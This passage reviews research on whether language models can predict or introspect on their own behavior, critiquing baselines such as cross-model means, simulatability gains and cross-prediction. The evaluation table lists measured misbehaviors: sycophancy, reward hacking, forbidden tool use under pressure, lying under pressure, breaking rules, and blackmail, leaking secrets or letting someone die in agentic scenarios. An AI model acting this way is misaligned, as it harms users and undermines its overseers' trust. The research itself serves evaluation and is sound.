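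- its answer after step-by-step reasoning, averaged over 10 runs, which is the behavior to be predicted
- its immediate answer, without reasoning
- its prediction, also without reasoning, of what it would conclude after reasoning

They measured the distance from the reasoned answer to each of the other two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the reasoned answer and q is the estimate, the divergence is:

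KL(p‖q) = p_A × ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B × ln(p_B / q_B)

The divergence between p and q is 0 when the two agree and grows quickly when q gives a very low probability to an option that is likely under p. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that this definitively shows that models have access to their long-term behavior without carrying out the reasoning.

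That conclusion is too strong, because a less confident estimate can also reduce the divergence. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, but its immediate answer gives A 98%. The divergence is 0.58. If the model predicts 80%, the divergence falls to 0.03, which looks like excellent self-knowledge, but a predictor that uses no information and gives 50% for every dilemma would get 0.08. If GPT-5.2's immediate answers were overconfident, asking it to predict a future decision could have reduced the divergence just by making its estimates less confident. Comparing its predictions with a constant 50% estimate would be a simple control for this.

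Asking a model to predict its future answer may also make it analyze the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences the computation, was more spread out when the model predicted its future answer than when it answered immediately. In one example, copying this attention pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, the prediction could improve because the model analyzes the dilemma better, not because it has information about its own tendencies. Asking the model what a careful AI system in general would conclude could help separate these explanations.

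### Are other models a strong enough comparison?

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another, without finetuning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the size and meaning of this advantage depend on how the researchers combine the other models' scores.

The paper's main text describes the comparison as the mean over all other models. A mean is easy to beat if it includes poor predictors. Suppose a model predicts its own behavior with 60% accuracy, and three other models predict that behavior with 66%, 52% and 44% accuracy. The model is 6 points ahead of the others' mean of 54%, but 6 points behind the best of them. An outside observer who could choose a predictor would choose the best one, and privileged access should give the model an advantage over that predictor too. Because the top scorer may have done well partly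 by luck, the observer should choose it on one half of the questions and compare it with the model on the other half.

The caption of the corresponding chart instead describes an average of the best-scoring models, which would be a harder comparison. The benchmark's results table is also unclear. Its "Self Introspection" row has an average score of 64.19%, below five of the ten named models, but Naphade and colleagues don't explain what the rows measure. If the named rows show how well each model predicts other models, then five of them predict others better, on average, than models predict themselves.

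An appendix makes the comparison fairer by adjusting the score of each predictor-target pair for how good the predictor is in general and how easy the target is to predict. If a model's score for predicting itself is still positive after this adjustment, general skill cannot explain it.

This adjustment still doesn't account for similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses other researchers' argument that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than expected given its perfect similarity to itself. A mean over all other models can't test this because it includes many dissimilar ones. A better test would plot accuracy against similarity for pairs of different models and check whether self-predictions lie above the trend.

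Averaging the scores of several predictors also wastes information. If the predictors make mistakes on different questions, their majority vote can be more accurate than any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar use a different kind of average, the cross-model mean, which is based on other models' actual behavior rather than their predictions.

Some tasks in Introspect-Bench need little self-knowledge. In Heads-Up, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word. All ten named models in the results table scored above 90%, which suggests that almost any capable reader could guess the word from the clues. Including such a task in an overall average makes that average a weaker measure of introspection.

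### An observer with and without an explanation

The same kind of comparison can measure how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed an observer a question and a model's answer, then asked the observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. They then repeated the test with the model's explanation of its first answer included. In one example, a model assesses the risk of heart disease in two patients whose profiles differ only in age. If its answer changes, a good explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

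They call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. The formula has the same form as the skill score, but it replaces the majority-answer baseline with an observer that already has the question and one answer. A negative NSG means the explanation lowered the observer's accuracy.

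Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The paired questions differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which have a different structure. Five language models served as observers. NSG was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%.

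Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers. By sampling many answers, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect observer could reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, or about 46% and 38% of those estimated maximums.

The gain from explanations also depends on the observer. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations. Qwen3-32B, which was tested on a larger set of pairs, was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and 76.9% with them. The weaker observers often expected a model to change its answer when it did not. When the model kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. A predictor that always expects no change would never make this mistake, so its accuracy would be a natural baseline.

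Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of models. In an additional test on the Qwen 3 family, the observer without an explanation saw only the second question, not the model's first answer. With this baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain instead of the smallest. It nearly always chooses the same answer within a dataset, so its first answer is very informative about its second, and its explanation adds little more.

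Mayne and colleagues tested whether the source of the explanation matters by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same first answer. The table shows the resulting NSG for up to three top models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
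| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned salary, position, age and education. When the second question described someone with more education and more time at the company, all five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

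But another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the accuracy gain that observers got from the model's own explanation. Observers without explanations were wrong about 28% of the time, so the model's own explanation added only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy over another model's. Explanations seem to help mostly by offering a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

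Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. Some of it could come from the reasoning a model writes before its explanation, but the Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning and still had an advantage. Similarity between models is harder to rule out as a cause, because the design excludes explanations from the same family, which probably contains the most similar models. The other model also explained its own decision and had no record of how the first model behaves, so the experiment does not show whether a second model with that record could write an equally useful explanation.

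In these results, an observer uses the model's explanation of one decision to predict its decision in another case, whereas in self-prediction the model makes the prediction itself. An explanation can be informative even if the model could not have predicted its own answer in the second case. The model can also confidently give a wrong explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

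## Predicting a model from how other models behave

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything that distinguishes it from other models. For example, it might correctly say that it would give in to a user more often about law than about arithmetic, but the same may be true of almost every AI assistant. Companies train assistants on overlapping text and for similar purposes. The text also includes many descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so a model can learn the general pattern and state it in the first person.

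*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences, favoring technical jobs over real estate and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. If one model had predicted that it would rather explain a concept, it would probably have been right, but so would someone who made that prediction after seeing only the other 19 models' choices.

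Blandfort and Pawar designed their study around this problem. They compare a model's statements about itself with predictions made using only other models, or by asking about AI agents in general.

### Nine evaluations and fifteen methods

Each of the nine evaluations measures how often a model shows a behavior under different conditions. The predictor has to identify the conditions where the rate is higher.

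| Evaluation | Behavior | What differs between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | MMLU subject |
| Capability | Answers an exam question correctly | MMLU subject |
| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | MMLU subject |
| DiscrimEval | Treats applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently by demographic group | Topic and group |
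| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | Task scenario |
| τ²-bench policy | Breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer | Task |
| τ²-bench transfer | Hands the customer over to a human | Task |
| MASK | Asserts something it does not believe under pressure | Topic and style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | Scenario and type of threat |

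The study's twelve model entries cover only nine models. Six are small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning.

The fifteen prediction methods vary in what information the predictor gets. Some questions only describe the situation, while others add the model's measured rates in other conditions or show the exact test questions. The methods also vary in whom the question is about and whether it asks for a rate or a choice between two situations. In two of the methods, another model writes similar scenarios and the researchers count what the tested model does in them, instead of asking a question.

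With so many methods, some could do well by luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore chose each method's wording and settings on one part of the data, then scored the method once on a held-out test split. For sycophancy, they used 34 of the 57 MMLU subjects for development and 23 for the test. They kept agentic misalignment out of development. They also wrote down 13 expected outcomes before scoring the test split. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

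### One model's sycophancy

To predict how often Llama-3.3-70B gives in on law questions, the researchers use the cross-model mean, which is the average of the other models' measured rates on those questions. If three other models gave in 20%, 30% and 70% of the time, for instance, the prediction for Llama would be 40%. Across the 23 test subjects, the correlation between these predictions and Llama's measured rates was 0.37, even though the method doesn't involve asking Llama about its own behavior.

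Llama's own answers were less useful. Its direct self-report was the constant 0% described earlier. The researchers then showed it each test question with the user's objection and asked it to predict how it would respond. Averaged by subject, these predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behavior.

The prediction depends on which other models are in the average. When the researchers predict GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, they exclude GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, because it has the same weights and is almost a copy. They keep other models from the same company, such as Llama 4 Maverick when predicting Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B is less typical than most of the pool, since the cross-model mean predicts sycophancy at 0.67 on average.

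### Replacing the model in the question

The table gives the average correlations over all usable combinations of model and evaluation.

| Prediction | Information used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct self-report | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Self-prediction with history | The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Outside analyst | The same history | 0.28 |
| Self-prediction with items | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
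| Generic-subject control | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Cross-model mean | Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Self-prediction improves from 0.04 to 0.24 when the model can see the questions. But asking about the model itself does not help. With the same questions shown, answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behavior slightly better than its answers about itself did. The difference was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 in favor of the generic question to 0.03 in favor of self-prediction. The models' answers about themselves also tended to be more flattering.

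The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which read each model's measured history and predicted its remaining rates. Its predictions beat those the models made from their own histories by 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19. This could mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is better at extrapolating from a list of rates. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models make predictions from its own history and from the histories of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own history and 0.25 for another model's, so when the same model did the reading, it gained nothing from the history being its own.

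The 0.35 for other models' answers needs more caution as evidence against self-knowledge. Each of those models was describing itself, not the model whose behavior the researchers were predicting, but the result comes from an average over many models, and averaging cancels out individual mistakes. A model's answers about itself could predict its behavior better than any other single model's answers do and still predict it less well than the average.

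### Identity transfer

In the generic-subject control, a model asked to predict "capable AI agents in general" might imagine what it would do itself and report that. Its generic answers would then draw on self-knowledge, so the equal scores would not show that the model lacks it.

Identity transfer avoids both problems. The researchers score one model's answers about itself against the measured behavior of every model in the pool. They repeat this for each model and arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each answering model and a column for each behaving model. Scores on the diagonal show how well each model's answers fit its own behavior. If the answers capture what is particular to each model, these scores should be higher than the rest.

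With the exact questions shown, the answers fit the answering model's own behavior at 0.27 and other models' behavior at 0.25. Since a single other model's answers are about as good as the model's own, the higher figure of 0.35 probably comes from averaging.

The remaining advantage of 0.02 isn't stable across evaluations. In the development data, it was concentrated in PropensityBench and Capability. Blandfort and Pawar expected the same in the test, but it was −0.11 on PropensityBench and 0.03 on Capability. The overall advantage is also about the same size when the question names no particular model, so it is poor evidence that the word "you" prompts a model to use knowledge about itself.

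A further experiment on the development data suggests that such an advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model's predictions can resemble its own behavior even when it is asked about another model. The researchers asked the six smaller models to predict themselves and one another by name on the Capability questions. Predictions correlated with the named model's behavior at 0.41 when the predictor was asked about itself and at 0.21 when it was asked about another model. But the predictions about other models correlated at 0.28 with the predictor's own behavior.

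The likely reason is that a model has to work through a chemistry question to judge how hard it is for anyone. Its own difficulties with the question then affect its prediction, whichever model the researchers name. Blandfort and Pawar accept that this is a kind of privileged information. However, it comes from processing the question, not from a description the model has of itself, and it makes predictions about other models worse.

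### How similar are the other models?

Even a large advantage on the diagonal could come from a model's perfect similarity to itself, the problem noted earlier for Introspect-Bench.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 open models. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality and measured how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than the other. Separately, they asked it questions such as which sentence is better English. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

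The pool included versions of the same OLMo model that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. These versions are the most demanding comparison because they share almost everything except their exact weights. Song and colleagues used a regression to control for how closely two models' probabilities agreed. With that control, a model's answers to the grammar questions fit its own probabilities no better than they fit another model's.

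The researchers did not finetune these models to predict themselves, and they tested knowledge of language, so their results do not settle whether models finetuned for self-prediction can predict their own choices. But the results show why the choice of pool matters. Blandfort and Pawar have only nine models, with no near-twins among them after the exclusions. If they had found a large self-advantage, they would have needed more closely related models to interpret it. Because they found almost no self-advantage, the lack of such models does little to weaken their conclusion.

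### What is left after subtracting shared behavior

A model's answers may predict its behavior less accurately than the cross-model mean does and still contain information that the mean lacks. Blandfort and Pawar test for this by computing the partial correlation between the answers and the behavior, controlling for the cross-model mean. The partial correlation was 0.04 for direct self-report, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.12 for self-prediction with the exact questions, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Sycophancy and DiscrimEval accounted for most of the correlation for self-prediction, with partial correlations of 0.21 and 0.15.

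So the answers do add a little, but this need not be self-knowledge. The cross-model mean averages only a few models, and many of the rates rest on 20 questions, so it is an imperfect measure of what the models have in common. A model could infer from the questions a difficulty that affects all assistants but that the average misses. This would appear in the partial correlation as new information about the model.

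In practice, what a model's own answers add to the cross-model mean is hard to use. On the development data, the researchers combined the two using weights learned from the data. The combination reached an average correlation of 0.56, about the same as the cross-model mean alone on those evaluations. On DiscrimEval, it did slightly better than the mean alone, 0.53 to 0.49.

### How much there is to know

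A failure to find self-knowledge means little if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of each model's behavior is specific to that model. Suppose a model's measured rates vary between conditions because of effects common to all models, effects particular to this model, and measurement noise. Let r_pool be the correlation between the measured rates and the cross-model mean, and c the noise ceiling.

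The square of r_pool is the share of all variation that the cross-model mean accounts for. The square of c is the reliability, the share of all variation that is not noise. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the reliable variation that the cross-model mean accounts for. The rest is the self-specific share:

self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

For Llama's sycophancy, r_pool is 0.37. If the ceiling c is 0.85, the share is 1 − (0.37 / 0.85)² = 0.81, so about four fifths of the reliable differences between subjects would be particular to Llama. On Capability, models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, and the average r_pool is 0.83. With the same ceiling, the share would be only about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar estimate.

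This is why a null result on Capability is uninformative. Suppose a predictor captured perfectly how a model differs from the others but nothing about what they have in common. Its correlation with the measured rates would be c times the square root of the self-specific share, or 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. With 23 subjects, chance alone can easily shift a single model's correlation by 0.2, so a correlation of 0.17 would be very hard to detect.

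The share is also low for reward hacking, at about 0.10. It is 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for τ²-bench transfer, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for τ²-bench policy. In principle, this makes the airline tasks the best place to look for self-knowledge. But they have only seven test conditions, and the model must predict how each conversation will go from its opening alone. A poor prediction may therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation.

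DiscrimEval is a better test because it has 33 test conditions, plenty of model-specific behavior, and questions the model can see in full. The models' predictions scored 0.26 whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. This null result is much stronger evidence than the one on Capability, although the positive partial correlation of 0.15 means there could still be a small self-specific signal.

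The formula probably overstates the share. It counts behavior that models have in common as self-specific whenever the cross-model mean fails to capture it, and the noise ceiling is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier. Some of the remaining variation may also be stable but impossible for a model to report. Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound and use it to rank the evaluations, not to measure exactly how much self-knowledge was available.

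The self-specific share also depends on the pool, because it measures how a model differs from a particular set of others. If the researchers added ten slightly modified copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the cross-model mean would predict Llama almost perfectly and Llama's self-specific share would fall toward zero, even though Llama had not changed. With a pool of very unusual models, nearly everything about Llama would look specific to it.

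### The cross-model mean is not a pass mark

Blandfort and Pawar state that the cross-model mean is a tool for separating shared from model-specific behavior, not a baseline that self-prediction must beat. An outside average that beats a model's self-prediction is therefore not enough to show that the model fails, although they present the Llama example (0.24 compared with 0.53) that way elsewhere.

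Their more careful reading is right, because the cross-model mean uses thousands of measurements of other models under the same conditions as the test, and a model answering from a description has no such data. The model could know its own peculiarities and still do worse than the mean. On Capability, for example, the predictor with a correlation of 0.17 would do worse than the cross-model mean, which has a correlation of 0.83. Beating the mean would not prove self-knowledge either, since the mean has a correlation of −0.09 on the τ²-bench policy tasks and almost any predictor beats it there.

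The case against self-knowledge rests on comparisons that hold the information fixed. A model's answers about AI agents in general are as accurate as its answers about itself, and its answers about itself fit other models almost as well as they fit the model. Blandfort and Pawar also measured the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about a generic agent. If this difference contained self-knowledge, it should be larger in conditions where the model shows the behavior more often than the average across models. They found no reliable relation between the two.

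### Stronger models

More capable models might predict their own behavior better. Several of the frontier models almost never misbehaved in the agentic evaluations, which left little to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on four evaluations: sycophancy, Capability, reward hacking and DiscrimEval. The frontier models' direct self-reports were more accurate by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

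The interval is too wide to show that the groups are equal. An improvement of 0.17 would be several times the average self-report correlation of 0.04. The researchers had planned to claim that frontier models have no meaningful advantage if the interval stayed below 0.05. It did not, so they report only that they found no difference. Across all twelve entries, models with higher MMLU scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

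When models saw the exact questions, the average correlation was 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behavior, but it helped at least as much with predictions about AI agents in general. For GPT-5.5, reasoning raised the correlation by 0.06 for predictions about itself and by 0.26 for generic ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 0.19 and 0.28. This suggests that reasoning helps models work out how an assistant would respond to a question, rather than how they differ from other assistants.

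The measurements date from June to August 2026 and use only low levels of reasoning. They don't rule out better self-knowledge in stronger models.

### Preferences that no other model has

Statistical controls can subtract only the shared behavior that researchers measure. Another approach is to give a model a tendency that nobody could guess from how other models behave. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with random preferences in *Self-Interpretability*.

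They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, is always choosing between condos, which differ in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. The value of an option is the weighted sum of its attributes, after rescaling each attribute to a common range:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

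Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for size and −40 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. One has a size of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.2 on the rescaled range, so it scores 72 − 8 = 64. The other has 0.5 and 0.6, so it scores 40 − 24 = 16. Macbeth chooses the larger condo with the lower ceiling.

Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of the 100 decision-makers, using training examples that never mentioned the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the models gave each factor. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

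Finally, in new conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The models could not see any of their earlier choices, but their reports correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 and 0.50.

Common sense can't explain this, since Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo as a large one. To check, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions. Their reports were almost uncorrelated with the recovered weights (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini). The small correlation for GPT-4o may reflect ordinary preferences that the finetuning did not completely replace. General knowledge therefore leaves most of the 0.54 correlation unexplained.

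The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also improved reports about new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These gains on ordinary preferences are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were not randomly assigned and a model could guess them from common sense. If a model assumes that most people like large condos, it will choose large condos and also report a high weight for size. Training may have only taught it to express such assumptions as numbers. Comparing its reports with the weights that other models use for the same decision-makers would help distinguish this from self-knowledge.

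### What the random preferences establish

Accurate reports of random weights can still arise in more than one way. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they note that training on the choices may also have instilled a tendency to give matching reports. Singh and colleagues say the experiment controls strongly for guessing from the input, but that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring the decision as it happens.

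*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the result more favorably, connecting it with experiments in which models trained to prefer risky options then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues obtained such descriptions even when training could change only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* concludes that this kind of self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

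*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a follow-up on how reports develop during training, repeated the random-preference experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before any finetuning, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, which is the confound that random weights remove.

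After finetuning, models of every size chose according to the new preferences, but only the largest began to report them. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their choices. In a more lightly trained version of the largest model, the choices matched the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, while the reports matched the choices at only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn a preference without being able to report it, and accurate reports can appear much later without any training on reports.

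Atkinson and colleagues also compared which of the newly trained weights contributed to choices and which to reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, similarity averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This result counts against the idea that accurate reports rely on an entirely separate store of facts about the preferences. It doesn't show that a model observes itself choosing, since a choice and a report could both draw on the same stored preference.

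*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design with a similar advantage. The researchers make many copies of one model and train a different known behavior into each, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. Nobody could tell which copy has which behavior just from knowing how AI assistants generally behave. Without further training, under 10% of the reports from Qwen3 models named the right behavior. The researchers then trained a single add-on to make all the copies report their behaviors.

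Knowing how models generally behave is useless for predicting tendencies implanted by training, but a model that reports such tendencies accurately does not necessarily have privileged access to them. Plunkett and colleagues recovered their models' preference weights by applying logistic regression to the models' choices, so an outside observer with enough of those choices could state the weights too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 examples, so each could presumably have described the other's preferences about as well as its own. The experiment shows that a model can report something it did not share with models in general, but not that it can do so better than a second model with the same training data.

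## Training a second model on the first model's behavior

Cross-prediction tests whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on the same data. The second model learns from thousands of examples of the first model's behavior. In the explanation experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the other model had no such examples, so it was a weak baseline.

### How the test works

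Binder and colleagues call the first model M1 and the second M2. Suppose Llama 70B is the target, meaning the model whose behavior both must predict, and GPT-4o is the outsider. The steps are:

1. Finetune Llama on hypothetical questions labelled with its own measured behavior. This produces M1.
2. Run M1 on the training prompts, and finetune GPT-4o on hypothetical questions labelled with M1's behavior. This produces M2.
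3. Ask both models hypothetical questions from the held-out datasets.
4. Run M1 on the prompts themselves and count how many of each model's predictions match its behavior.
5. Swap the roles, with GPT-4o as the target and Llama as the outsider.

M2 learns from M1's answers rather than the original Llama's because the first round of finetuning slightly changes Llama's behavior. This should help M2 a little, since it learns from the exact model it has to predict, while M1 learned from the original Llama. Both models get the same number and mix of examples.

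The swap guards against differences in general ability. Suppose a predictor's accuracy is the sum of three things: its skill, how easy the target is to predict, and a bonus b that it gets only when predicting itself. With Llama as the target, Llama's lead over GPT-4o is b plus any advantage in skill. With GPT-4o as the target, GPT-4o's lead is b minus that same advantage. Averaging the two leads cancels the difference in skill:

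b = [(A_LL − A_GL) + (A_GG − A_LG)] / 2

A_GL is GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama, A_LL is Llama's accuracy at predicting itself, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

A positive b is evidence of privileged access only if M2 learned about as much from the examples as any outside observer could. If M2 had too few examples, or if its own behavior interfered with describing M1's, then M1 has only outperformed a weak observer.

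### The first results

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted themselves better than they predicted each other.

| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 |

The formula gives b as about 15 points. It also puts Llama's prediction skill about 2 points above GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Superior ability therefore can't explain why each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

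GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior only 0.8 points better than other models trained on that behavior did. Binder and colleagues report this lead as statistically significant (p = 0.002), but elsewhere in the paper they dismiss a 1-point gain because two finetuning runs can differ by that much. On new prompts from the training datasets, the other models predicted GPT-3.5 better than it predicted itself. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer without writing anything down.

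Models trained on another model's behavior predict it surprisingly poorly. If the majority-answer baseline for GPT-4o is near 32.6%, as estimated earlier, Llama's skill score for predicting GPT-4o is about 0.06, compared with about 0.25 for GPT-4o itself. Even after training on about 30,000 examples of GPT-4o's behavior, Llama was barely more accurate than always guessing GPT-4o's most common answer. Either the examples contain little that carries over to new datasets, or Llama was poor at learning what does.

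M1 might also have known more about itself before the experiment, for instance from descriptions in its original training data. Any such advantage was small, since no model did much better than the baseline without the experiment's training. Only the predictions of Llama and GPT-4o matched their own behavior noticeably better than they matched other models' behavior.

Predicting how likely each answer is is harder for the second model than predicting the most likely answer, because the training labels recorded only the latter. For second characters on the animal lists, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 21.3 percentage points after cross-prediction training, compared with 8.7 for Llama after self-prediction training. But Llama's self-prediction advantage was clear only for second characters and first words, not for whether a choice fits a described attitude or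 is one of several named options. Those last two properties are closer to what safety evaluators want to know.

In older work, researchers studied whether a model can tell which questions it will answer correctly. Binder and colleagues found one cross-prediction test in that work, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and described its results as mixed but generally positive for models at the level of GPT-3.

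### Would more examples help the outsider?

To check whether M2 had too little data, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of another model's behavior. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples when predicting Llama, and at 36.2% after about 20,000 when predicting GPT-4. Llama and GPT-4 predicted their own behavior with 48.5% and 49.6% accuracy.

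The 35.2% is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, although both figures are for GPT-4o predicting Llama. A separate finetuning run or a different selection of questions could explain the difference. Using the higher figure reduces Llama's lead from 16.7 to 13.3 points, which is still large. But if results for the same pair of models can differ by more than 3 points between analyses, GPT-3.5's 0.8-point lead means very little.

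The plateau shows that more examples of the same kind would not help M2, but more varied examples still might. M2 has to predict how Llama continues a list of animals from how it continues lists of countries and colors, and 10,000 more country lists may add no information about animals. M1 can instead draw on whatever it would do with the animal list.

However, transfer between datasets cannot fully explain the models' advantage in predicting themselves. Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-4 also beat the outsider on new prompts from the datasets used in training, where the outsider had seen many closely related examples. A more carefully trained outsider might have done better, since the researchers mostly used default or inherited settings and a single pass through the data.

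### An outsider that did as well

The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether they would give in to a user. Llama predicted whether "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, reached 76.5%.

Without the second model, Llama's score would look like good evidence of self-knowledge. But the second model reached the same accuracy by training on Llama's behavior. Binder and colleagues also found no self-prediction advantage when models had to say whether an opinion in the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's view that the answer is B, had influenced their answer.

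A likely reason is that a model gives in more often on questions that look difficult, and any capable outside model could learn this rule from the labels. Self-simulation may also be less useful here, because the model has to predict how it would react to a later message instead of what it would say next. The advantage is missing for one of the few behaviors in the study that matter for safety.

### The second model's habits

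The wording of the questions may put the second model, M2, at a disadvantage. Binder and colleagues use the same wording for both models, so GPT-4o is asked about the response "you" gave, but the correct answers describe Llama. They expect training on tens of thousands of examples to overcome any confusion, and report that early experiments supported this.

Later evidence suggests that a model's own habits can survive such training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In one version, they replaced some or all of the labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behavior. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of the examples. During training, a penalty kept Qwen's answers to the multiple-choice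 questions close to its original ones.

Even when Qwen was trained only on labels describing Llama, its predictions fit its own behavior better than they fit Llama's. They matched Qwen's behavior in 69% of cases, down from 88% when the labels described Qwen. In cross-prediction, M2 is also trained on another model's behavior, so it may fail partly because it still predicts its own behavior.

Guo and colleagues take this as support for privileged access, and it suggests that a model's predictions draw on its own behavior. But it also means that cross-prediction can exaggerate a model's advantage in predicting itself. Suppose two models give the same answer to 40 of 100 prompts, and each always predicts its own answer, whichever model it was trained to predict. Each gets 100 predictions right about itself and 40 about the other, a lead of 60 points. If an observer without this bias could learn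 from the examples to get 70 right, the true advantage over outsiders would be only 30 points.

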